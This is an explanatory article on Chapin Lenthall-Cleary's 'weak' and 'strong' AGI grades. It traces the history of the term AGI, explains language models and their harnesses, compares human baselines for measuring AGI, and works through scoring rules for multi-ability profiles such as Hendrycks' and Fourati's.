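# Strong and weak AGI: measuring general intelligence by computer tasks or by reasoning

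## What do "strong AGI" and "weak AGI" mean?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for an AI system whose ability is general, roughly as a person's is, rather than confined to one kind of task. The people who build and forecast AI have never agreed on which abilities such a system must have, which makes it hard to classify a system that is very good at one thing and very bad at another. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent examples of hard mathematics produced by AI, including a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up to infinity in a finite time when an outside force drives the fluid. Suppose a system capable of such a proof helps someone plan a house move, learns about their budget, cat and landlord, and a week later has kept none of it. Whether that system is generally intelligent depends on which abilities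 the definition requires.

Strong AGI means a system that can do everything an average person can do on a computer, including picking up last week's work where it stopped. Weak AGI requires human-level reasoning but allows gaps elsewhere, such as in long-term memory, perception, or online learning (gaining lasting knowledge or skill while in use, after the main training has ended).

### The proposal and its grades

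Both terms, in this sense, come from Chapin Lenthall-Cleary, who designs reasoning tests for people and AI models. In *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Lenthall-Cleary (2025) objected to definitions under which AGI must be able to do anything that any human can do. Some humans are geniuses, so meeting such a definition would require genius, and almost everyone would fail. The post instead proposed three grades of AGI and, above them, two grades of artificial superintelligence (ASI).

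| Term | What the system must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Baby AGI | Solve new problems at a level well inside the human range, even if below average |
| Weak AGI | Reason as well as an average person; it may lack long-term memory, perception or online learning |
| Strong AGI | Do everything an average person can do on a computer |
| Weak ASI | Do everything that the most capable humans can do |
| Strong ASI | Perform far above the most capable humans |

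The steps on this scale measure different things. Baby and weak AGI differ only in how well they handle problems that are new to them. Strong AGI requires the same level of reasoning as weak AGI, but a wider range of other abilities. "Weak" and "strong" therefore refer to breadth of ability for AGI and to level of ability for ASI. Any strong AGI is also a weak AGI, because an average person at a computer has to reason, but a weak AGI need not be a strong one. A system could reason better than every living mathematician and still fall short of strong AGI because it forgets its users. It would also fall short of weak ASI, since the most capable humans have that kind of memory. The scheme has no name for a system with good memory and vision that reasons poorly.

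A reader of the post objected to "everything an average person can do" because most people do not know the rules of chess, yet one would expect an AGI to play a passable game. The reader suggested comparing the system with a median person who has had a month of training in the task. Lenthall-Cleary accepted a version of this, in which strong AGI would match the median person who has had suitable training, and the system could have the same training if it needed it. No system could know an organisation's classified procedures without being taught them. The amendment is sensible, but it makes the standard harder to meet than it first appears, because a system that cannot retain its training will fail tasks that a new employee masters in a few weeks.

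In 2025 Lenthall-Cleary thought that baby AGI clearly existed and was at most two years old. The first example was either GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, or one of the early reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Lenthall-Cleary leaned slightly towards the latter. Weak AGI seemed "almost here". *Starburst* (Lenthall-Cleary, 2026), a post about a puzzle game that tests reasoning, still defined strong AGI as average human ability at anything a person can do on a computer. The post also suggests that a person who could reason but lacked the other abilities might be smart and have encyclopedic knowledge, but be scatterbrained, plan badly over long periods and have trouble with long-term memory. Lenthall-Cleary concedes that such people are rare, but doesn't consider them wholly alien.

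The upper grades matter mainly because other writers use "AGI" for them. Many define AGI as an agent that can "do anything humans can", meaning that it matches or beats the best human at every task. To Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault, in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, that sounds like weak ASI. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, draw the lines differently. Their AGI is about as intelligent as a single person, with median human performance on most cognitive tasks, which requires more than reasoning but less than "everything". Their ASI has to beat large, well-organised groups of experts at virtually all tasks, for example tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years. A system level with the best individual humans would be weak ASI in Lenthall-Cleary's scheme, but Genewein and colleagues would place it somewhere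 between AGI and ASI, though they allow that one could arguably call it a form of superintelligence.

### Older meanings of "strong" and "weak"

Readers who know the older terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" may well misread "strong AGI" and "weak AGI". In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle defined weak AI as the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for example because they let researchers state and test hypotheses precisely. He defined strong AI as the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. Searle did not object to weak AI and wrote the paper to argue against strong AI.

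The argument uses a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that matches symbols to other symbols purely by their shapes. People outside pass in a story in Chinese and then questions about it, and the person follows the rules to pass symbols back out. If the rules are good enough, the answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but the person doesn't understand a word of the story. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing the person lacks, so running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding. Some critics reply that the whole system understands, meaning the person, the rulebook and the scratch paper together. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules and do every step mentally, outside the room, and would still understand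 no Chinese.

Searle grants that the room answers as well as a native speaker, but argues that nothing in it understands. Strong AGI and weak AGI, by contrast, are claims about performance only. If a machine could do every computer task as well as an average person, it would be a strong AGI, and a follower of Searle could accept this while still denying that it understood anything.

A second old usage contrasts narrow systems with flexible ones. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) uses "weak AI" for intelligence narrower than a human's, such as that of a chess computer or a route planner, and "strong AI" for intelligence closer to a human's in its flexibility. It treats chatbots that converse and write on many subjects as a sign that strong AI is arriving. Weak AGI is general by definition, at least in its reasoning, so it is not weak AI in this sense. A chatbot that counts as a step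 towards "strong AI" in this vocabulary might be only a baby AGI in Lenthall-Cleary's. Some researchers also use "strong AI" as a synonym for AGI, and others, as *Learning to Play* (2026) warns, use it for machines that have conscious experience. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a question about "weakly general AI" that has its own criteria.

### Where "AGI" came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a draft for a talk by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud used it to name one of two technologies that might upset the military balance in the first decades of the twenty-first century. The other was molecular manufacturing, the building of products atom by atom with machines that can copy themselves. Gubrud feared that if either technology automated arms production, roughly equal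 powers would feel pressed to start a build-up before their rivals did. He treated the question of how to recognise a general intelligence as a side issue.

The phrase went unnoticed and was later reinvented. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel (2011) recalls that he didn't love the term much but thought it was better than the alternatives. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

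One of the alternatives was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil already used for roughly the same idea. Goertzel gives two reasons for avoiding it. The term implied that existing programs were "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting when the computer Deep Blue played chess well, and Searle had already used it for a thesis in philosophy. The 2025 proposal brings back the pair of adjectives that Goertzel had tried to keep out of the field. Goertzel favours "general" because it echoes the *g* factor, the common element that psychologists infer from the way people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. Goertzel also admits that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. Much of the later dispute is about how much generality is enough.

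The first researchers to adopt the new name were outsiders. Goertzel told the science writer George Musser that in the 1990s, anyone who talked of building real thinking machines was considered a "nutcase". These researchers expected machines to surpass the human level, which they saw as an arbitrary point on a longer scale. Musser (2026) writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the idea of generality has since merged with that of superhuman ability, although the two are independent. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at a narrow task, and the first large language models were general even though they could barely put a paragraph together. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google made this point to Musser. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued as early as 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to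 do.

The large laboratories now use "AGI" to name a goal, but they define it differently. OpenAI's founding charter defines it in terms of "most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's recent paper, with Legg among its authors, defines it in relation to the median person, as described above. Forecasters add more definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several in current use, including two that differ greatly. One requires a machine that can do most jobs as well as a typical human. The other requires a machine that equals or beats the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills.

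### Models, weights and the software around them

Nearly all the systems in dispute are built around a large language model, and the difference between the weak and strong standards is hard to follow without knowing how such a model works. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers inside it, often many billions of them.

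Training sets the model's weights, which start out more or less random. A training program feeds the model a passage from a book or a web page, compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually came next, and shifts the weights very slightly to make that word more likely. It repeats this with other passages an immense number of times. As Agüera y Arcas stresses to Musser, predicting the next word well requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world. For example, no one can reliably finish the sentence "The capital of Peru is" without knowing the capital of Peru. Developers then adjust the weights further by showing the model examples of good answers, or by setting it problems and strengthening whatever led to correct solutions.

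Once the developers release the model, its weights normally stay fixed. To write an answer, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text, predicts the next one from the longer text, and so on. This doesn't change the weights, even if millions of people use the model on the same day. After a year of conversations they are the same as on the day of release, unless the developers have trained the model again. Saying that language models "learn" therefore requires care. The issue comes up when Genewein and colleagues discuss AIXI, a theoretical ideal of an intelligent agent that learns from everything that happens to it. They note that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it is fair to compare it with a language model's design plus its training procedure, but not with the finished model.

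After training, a model has only its weights and the contents of its context window to work with. The window limits how much text (and, in many models, how many images) the model can take into account at one time. A chat program seems to remember a conversation because it sends the model the whole conversation again at every turn. A model can learn a great deal from the text in its window. For example, a user can explain the rules of an invented card game and then play it with the model. Researchers call this in-context learning, and in *Starburst* Lenthall-Cleary rates current models as good at it, in many cases far better than people. But this learning lasts only as long as the text stays in the window. In practice it may be lost sooner, because models tend to lose track of details before the window is full. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault call this shorter limit "attention length".

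The theorem-prover forgot about the budget, the cat and the landlord because those facts were only in Monday's context window and never reached the weights. When the user opened a new conversation a week later, the window was empty, so the model had no access to them.

They might have been somewhere else, however, because few people use a bare model. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, controls what text the model sees, which tools it can use and what is kept between steps. Much of this is ordinary programming. A speaker on a World Science Festival panel described it as classical AI under another name, full of loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, and argued that it accounts for most of the progress of the last couple of years. A typical harness puts the user's request into the context window with a list of available tools, such as a web browser or a program that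 runs code. The model writes a reply, which may include a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until a reply marks the task as finished. A harness can also save notes to a file and put them back into the window next Monday. This gives the model more long-term memory than it has alone, though Lenthall-Cleary considered it "very crude" in April 2026.

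People now use "AI agent" to mean a model that works through such a cycle towards a goal, choosing its own next steps. The word "agent" is much older than language models. *Can AI systems have free will?* quotes a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which describes the whole field of AI as the study of agents that "receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". A software agent's environment is mostly a computer. Its percepts are screenshots, files and error messages, and its actions are clicks, keystrokes and commands. The same weights can run behind a chat page that saves nothing between sessions or in an agent that keeps notes, and the two will differ in what they can do. Whether a system can do all that an average person does on a computer therefore depends on both the model and its harness.

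## Whose ability should set the standard?

The standard for strong AGI is the average person. Other definitions compare the system with any human, a well-educated adult, the median person after a month's training, or people who do a job for a living. People call all of these standards "human level" in conversation, although no human has ever met the most demanding one.

### "Anything a human can do"

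People can easily make the demand for genius that Lenthall-Cleary objected to without realizing it. Someone who says "anything a human can do" probably has an ordinary person in mind, but the phrase covers every task that at least one person can do. That includes developing general relativity, as Albert Einstein did, and winning the world chess championship, as Magnus Carlsen did. A system would have to match each of them at what they did best. Neither man would meet that standard himself, because he couldn't match the other in his field.

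Lenthall-Cleary calls the result an accidental sleight of hand. People introduce AGI as a human-level milestone, then argue that it must be far away because current models come nowhere near the threshold, even though almost no humans do either. If the first named milestone is far off, it is also easy to overlook how fast systems are passing the unnamed ones before it.

The best human is an awkward standard even for someone who accepts how high it is. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing AI systems with a large sample of people. They mention requiring a system to match the top score in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Testing more people can raise the maximum but never lower it. Genewein and colleagues point out that human performance also changes over time, because people with better textbooks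 and tools can do more. In the extreme case, humans could pass any test by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by basing their median on the people of today.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, doubt that even the best humans are a good measure. They argue that Magnus Carlsen is bad at chess compared with a modern chess program and looks good only compared with other people. They conclude that no definition tied to human ability deserves the word "general". They may be right about the word, but their argument doesn't help us decide which humans an AI system should match.

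### What people feared and hoped for

One reader of Lenthall-Cleary's post took the opposite view, that a definition of AGI is bad if it *includes* most humans. The reader argued that everything interesting humanity does depends on abilities most humans lack, so baby AGI has little to do with the dangers that made the term famous. People who have read for years that AGI might kill everyone will assume that anything called AGI has the properties they read about. The same argument applies to hopes for AGI, such as drug discovery, because the average person doesn't discover drugs.

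Lenthall-Cleary answered that those warnings were about superintelligence (ASI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject is titled *Superintelligence*, and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, attributes human extinction specifically to ASI. Lenthall-Cleary also saw little reason to keep a muddled usage just because it was established, when people can easily say which level they mean.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and related ideas in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper usually known as "Levels of AGI". They thought one of these, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, left open "which people?". Their own grading scheme used percentiles.

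| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional (at first called "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

The same levels apply to narrow systems, so the chess computer Deep Blue was an Exceptional Narrow AI. In September 2023 the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, because they were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other things. That rating is out of date, but the grades are still used, and Genewein and colleagues place what they call AGI at the Competent level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, repeats the grades along with a criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh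 and Iason Gabriel, who object that the scheme has five grades of performance but classes every system as either narrow or general. They prefer five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

Morris and colleagues expect economic disruption and lost jobs at the Expert level, and think that many of the most extreme risks, including threats to human existence, are most likely to emerge at the top two levels. This supports the substance of Lenthall-Cleary's view, since the abilities that people feared are far above average. But the reader has a point about usage, because Morris and colleagues still call the 99th-percentile grade "Exceptional AGI". Early definitions don't settle the matter, because they imply different standards. Gubrud's 1997 definition required systems usable almost anywhere in industry or war that would otherwise need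 human intelligence, and some of that work is beyond most people. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book required the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones, which most people have.

An average-person standard may also be met too late to show when to start worrying. Genewein and colleagues expect that the first system to reach the human median on most tasks will already be superhuman at many of them. A system becomes a strong AGI only when its weakest required ability reaches the average, and by then its strongest may have been dangerous for some time. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

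### Skilled adults and educated adults

The word "skilled" makes the Competent grade much harder to reach than its name suggests. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. If testers apply the same rule to other skills, a Competent AGI has to match the median Portuguese speaker, bookkeeper, tax lawyer and programmer, which no single person does. Genewein and colleagues describe the grade as "median human-level", which is a far lower standard for any skill that most people never acquire, such as programming.

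*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It specifies abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, and rules out a "superhuman aggregate" of everything such people know between them. It also distinguishes human-level AI from "economy-level" AI, which would need the specialised know-how of many occupations. But its sample questions range from the molecular shape of sulfur tetrafluoride to the use of contrapposto (a stance with the weight on one leg) in ancient sculpture. Many well-educated adults would miss one or the other, and a system needs full marks on all ten parts of the test to count as an AGI.

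Burnell and colleagues set a lower standard, using a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school (high school in the United States). They want a broad sample, but they require this schooling because they also want to predict how systems will do at real work, which calls on knowledge people usually gain in school. The sample would take the tests with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems.

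No measurement can show which of these groups is the right one. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that "intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes behaviour and approves of it, much as "health" does. Anyone who defines AGI therefore makes a judgement about which abilities are worth having. The paper objects, for instance, that Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks without explaining why. Strong AGI leaves them out too, since the words "on a computer" exclude most of a plumber's work. The criticism is fair, but some comparisons are still plainly more useful than others for answering a specific question, such as whether a system could take over a clerk's work.

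### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that, under this definition, a system must be capable across many kinds of work and able to do that work without a person directing every step.

This standard is higher than strong AGI in one way and lower in another. The average person would make a poor accountant, so a system could match the average person at everything and still not outperform accountants. But the standard covers only most paid work, so a system might meet it and still be hopeless at something nearly everyone does unpaid, such as following a family group chat for a year and remembering which relatives have fallen out.

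The charter also doesn't say which humans the system must outperform. Morris and colleagues match the definition to their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile. A reader who takes "humans" to mean the typical worker in each job would set the standard at about the 50th percentile.

Paid work is an attractive standard because it can be counted. In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. But some tasks that need intelligence have no clear price, as Morris and colleagues note, and a system may be capable of a job that law or custom prevents it from doing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that an economic definition assumes other kinds of work are worth less. Goldfeder and colleagues consider OpenAI's definition impossible to assess, because the tests would have to cover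 an ever-growing set of tasks.

OpenAI has its own partial test, GDPval, which covers economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) points out that OpenAI published no GDPval result when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A high score would have been limited evidence, because GDPval consists of one-off tasks, while people hold jobs for months or years.

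For a time, OpenAI also had a second definition of AGI. Its 2023 contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit, according to press reports cited by Tech Trenches. A narrow product could in principle earn that much, and a very general one might not. An amended deal in April 2026 made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of its technical progress. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2026 principles focus less on a future AGI and more on the present. The charter and its definition still stand.

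### Nobody is average at everything

Lenthall-Cleary thinks that a definition of general intelligence should include at least the average human, and arguably most humans. The definition of strong AGI may not meet this condition. Suppose that using a computer draws on ten abilities, and that doing "everything an average person can do" means being at or above the median in each. Half of all people are at or above the median in any one ability. If the ten abilities were statistically independent, (1/2)¹⁰ of people, or 1 in 1,024, would reach the median in all ten.

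Real abilities are not independent, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose instead that the scores are jointly normal (they follow bell curves that are linked in the simplest way) and that every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no linear link and 1 a perfect one. Each score then behaves like the sum of a common part *c*, which is the same for all ten of a person's abilities, and a separate part *s* for each ability, which varies as much as *c* does. If the median is set at zero, a person is above it in a given ability when *c* + *s* > 0, or *s* > −*c*. A person is above the median in all ten when −*c* is smaller than all ten separate parts. These eleven values are independent draws from the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be the smallest, and 1 in 11 people are above the median in every ability.

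By the same reasoning, the share of people who reach the median in all *n* abilities is 1 in *n* + 1, so for a hundred tasks it would be below 1%. People do far more than a hundred things on computers. Taken literally, strong AGI therefore excludes nearly everyone, the fault Lenthall-Cleary found in other definitions. The fault is much milder here, since few people reach the median in everything but nobody is known to reach the human record in everything.

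The same arithmetic applies to interpreting test results. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median in all ten of their cognitive faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately. But if the faculties correlate at 0.5, only 1 person in 11 is below the median in all ten, so a system just above the median in every faculty would beat only about 1 person in 11 in all of them. Another 1 in 11 would beat it in nearly every faculty, and everyone else would be better in some and worse in others.

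### Repairing the standard

The simplest fix is to lower the pass mark, allow a few failures, or both. The table shows the share of people who would pass under each rule, given the same two assumptions as before.

| Requirement | Abilities independent | Every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median or above in all ten | 0.1% | 9% |
| Median or above in at least nine | 1% | 18% |
| 10th percentile or above in all ten | 35% | 60% |
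| 10th percentile or above in at least nine | 74% | 77% |

Morris and colleagues allow failures. They expect that a system will have to pass a very high share of the tasks, but probably not all of them, because individual humans are also uneven and are still generally intelligent. The second row shows that allowing failures helps little by itself if the passing mark stays at the median. The last rule is the only one of the four that most people would pass under both assumptions.

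Another fix is to set a threshold for each task instead of ranking the system against people. For example, a system would pass a flight-booking task if it booked the right flight, regardless of how well the median traveller does it. Someone still has to decide which tasks to include. If a task qualifies when a bare majority of people can do it, the figures are close to those in the first row, since each person has only slightly better than an even chance at each task. If a task qualifies when nine people in ten can do it, the figures are those in the third row. Even then, with ten tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between the underlying abilities, two people in five would fail at least one.

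The last repair is to allow for training, as the reader who raised the example of chess suggested. This works well for tasks that people fail only because nobody has taught them the rules. But if the standard is the median person *after* training, half of the people still fall below it, because the median rises when everyone trains. Nobody could train for everything either, since a thousand tasks at a month each would take 83 years. "The median person after a month's training" is therefore a different imaginary person for each task. The allowance does change the kind of ability that the standard measures, because a strong AGI that may train first has to be able to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues divide definitions of AGI into those based on what a system can do straight away and those based on what it can learn to do. They prefer the second kind because one can measure how fast a system picks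 up a new task.

A standard that allows some failures also has to specify which ones. Two people who each fail one task in ten will mostly fail different tasks, for reasons such as poor spelling or impatience, whereas a system without long-term memory fails every task that needs it. If memory were one ability among ten, a rule requiring nine of the ten would classify that system as a strong AGI, even though Lenthall-Cleary proposed the name "weak AGI" for exactly such systems.

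## Which abilities separate the two standards, and how are they scored?

Strong AGI must have long-term memory, perception and online learning, while weak AGI can lack any of them. To tell the two apart, a tester has to score these abilities separately from reasoning and decide how much each gap should count. The most detailed attempt so far is *A Definition of AGI*, in which Hendrycks and colleagues divide the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten equally weighted areas. In 2025 they scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combines nearly the same area scores in a different way and puts GPT-5 at 24%.

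### The ten abilities

The ten abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is based on more than a century of factor analysis, which psychologists use to infer the *g* factor and less general abilities from test scores. The theory arranges these in three levels, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, about sixteen broad ones in the middle, and *g* at the top. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, publishers have revised nearly all the major individual intelligence tests to follow the theory since the late 1990s.

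Two of the broad abilities matter especially for AGI. Fluid intelligence is the capacity to reason in new situations without relying much on prior knowledge, and crystallized intelligence is accumulated knowledge and skill. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) reduce the list of ten abilities to these two in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. In people, fluid intelligence generally peaks and declines earlier in life, while crystallized intelligence lasts longer.

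Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. For the other abilities, they described tasks, gave sample questions, and scored the two models as follows. They call fluid reasoning "on-the-spot reasoning".

| Ability (10 marks each) | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture, common sense | 8 | 9 |
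| Reading and writing | Finding typos, answering questions about a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding the rule behind a pattern, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list of numbers, following the plot of a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation, keeping to a format agreed this week | 0 | 0 |
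| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing many uses for a pencil, not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Describing pictures, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting and moving a mouse pointer quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged", meaning far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. GPT-5 was strongest where it could draw on a vast amount of training text. It scored full marks for calculus but couldn't remember an address from earlier in the day. The 30 marks it gained over GPT-4 came mostly from reasoning, mathematics, hearing and vision, and none came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed.

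GPT-5 fell 43 marks short of the total, mostly on abilities that weak AGI doesn't require. It lost 20 marks for memory storage, vision and hearing. Another six, for working memory, belong with those 20 because GPT-5 lost them only when the material included sounds or images, and had full marks for text. Of the remaining 17, seven were for speed, largely in tasks that involve images, sounds or a mouse pointer, and six were for retrieval, mainly because GPT-5 often stated falsehoods as fact. It lost one mark for general knowledge.

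That leaves three marks for reasoning itself, two of them for induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples). In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) attribute most of this loss to poor visual perception. Adam Khoja also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. Their main evidence comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual pattern puzzles long used in IQ testing. The top models did worse than most people when given the puzzles as images. When given written descriptions instead, they scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because whoever describes a puzzle in words has already picked out the features that matter, which is part of solving it.

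All of these scores date from 2025. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compared several definitions of AGI in June 2026, and it also used evidence published in 2024 and 2025. Nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model, although Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the tasks so that anyone could grade a system by hand. The only update is Khoja's remark, in a later note on the article, that newer models had made an earlier forecast look more secure. The 57% therefore describes a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and is useful here mainly because the full profile behind it is public.

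### Turning ten scores into one

Getting a yes-or-no answer from a profile requires a rule for combining its parts. The table shows the results of applying six rules to GPT-5's marks, written as fractions of 1 (7 out of 10 becomes 0.7), and to the marks of two imaginary systems. The first is GPT-5 with 3 marks for memory storage instead of 0. The second has full marks for everything except memory storage, where it has 0.

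| Rule | Calculation | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with some storage | Perfect except for storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | Take the reasoning score and ignore the rest | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Arithmetic mean | Add the ten scores and divide by ten | 57% | 60% | 90% |
| Power mean, exponent 0.5 | Average the square roots and square the result | 49% | 57% | 81% |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root | 0% | 54% | 0% |
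| Harmonic mean | Divide ten by the sum of 1/score (a zero counts as zero overall) | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 0% | 30% | 0% |

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. A mark counts the same in every ability, so ten marks for mathematics and zero for memory add as much to the average as five for each.

The power mean with exponent 0.5 makes weaknesses count for more. The square roots of GPT-5's ten scores add up to about 7.0, so their average is 0.70, and squaring that gives 0.49. Because square roots rise fastest near zero, raising an ability from 0 marks to 1 adds about six times as much to the sum as raising it from 9 to 10.

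A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, because any product that contains a zero is zero. The rule is much less severe once no score is zero. Three marks for storage would raise GPT-5 from 0% to 54%, although its ordinary average would rise by only three points. Taking the minimum is harsher still. The result depends only on the lowest of the ten scores, so a laboratory could double its model's ability in most areas without changing it.

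Khoja and Hiscott's article opens by suggesting that we are "already halfway to AGI". If halfway means 50%, GPT-5 was past halfway by the arithmetic mean, just short of it by the power mean, and at 0% by the other three rules that use all ten scores. These results differ only because the rules combine the same ten scores in different ways.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% in total with zero for memory storage, as in the last column of the table, and still be severely limited by a form of "amnesia". They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile and not just the total, though few people who quote the 57% do this.

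The argument over scoring rules is more about partial progress than about the definition of AGI. Every rule in the table except reasoning alone gives 100% only to a system with full marks in all ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as 100%, so under their definition no strength can make up for a weakness. Below 100%, strengths can offset weaknesses, but the room for this shrinks quickly near the top. Khoja forecast a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system can average more than 95% only if it gets more than half marks in every ability, so even this target requires some memory storage.

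### Fourati's measure

Fourati objects to what decision theorists call compensability, the assumption that excellence in one area can offset failure in another. Human abilities depend on each other, and in many engineered systems the weakest component limits the whole. Fourati therefore wants a score that rewards "coherent sufficiency", meaning adequate ability in every essential area and no catastrophic failure in any.

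The formula covers a whole family of averages. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores and *p* is any exponent except zero, the power mean is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

*M*ₚ is the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* approaches −∞. The lower the exponent, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. Fourati sees no single correct exponent, so he averages *M*ₚ over all exponents from −1 to 1. This average is the area under the curve of *M*ₚ against *p*, divided by 2, the width of the range.

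| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati's starting total for GPT-5 is 58%, a point above the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues now give. The 16% is a geometric mean, which should be zero for any profile that contains a zero. It isn't zero because Fourati replaces any zero with a floor of one in a million to stop the formula from breaking down. The result depends heavily on the choice of floor. With the current marks, one in a million gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 15%, but one in a hundred would give 39% and one in a trillion would give 4%. Nobody can measure memory finely enough to choose between these floors, so we can learn nothing about GPT-5 from the 16%.

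The area score depends less on the floor, but raising the floor to one in a hundred would still lift GPT-5 from 24% to about 36%. Fourati also points out that the area scores are close to the models' results on two hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on one, the puzzle set ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on the other. This is weak support for the area score, because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles, and neither test measures the balance between abilities that the area score is supposed to capture.

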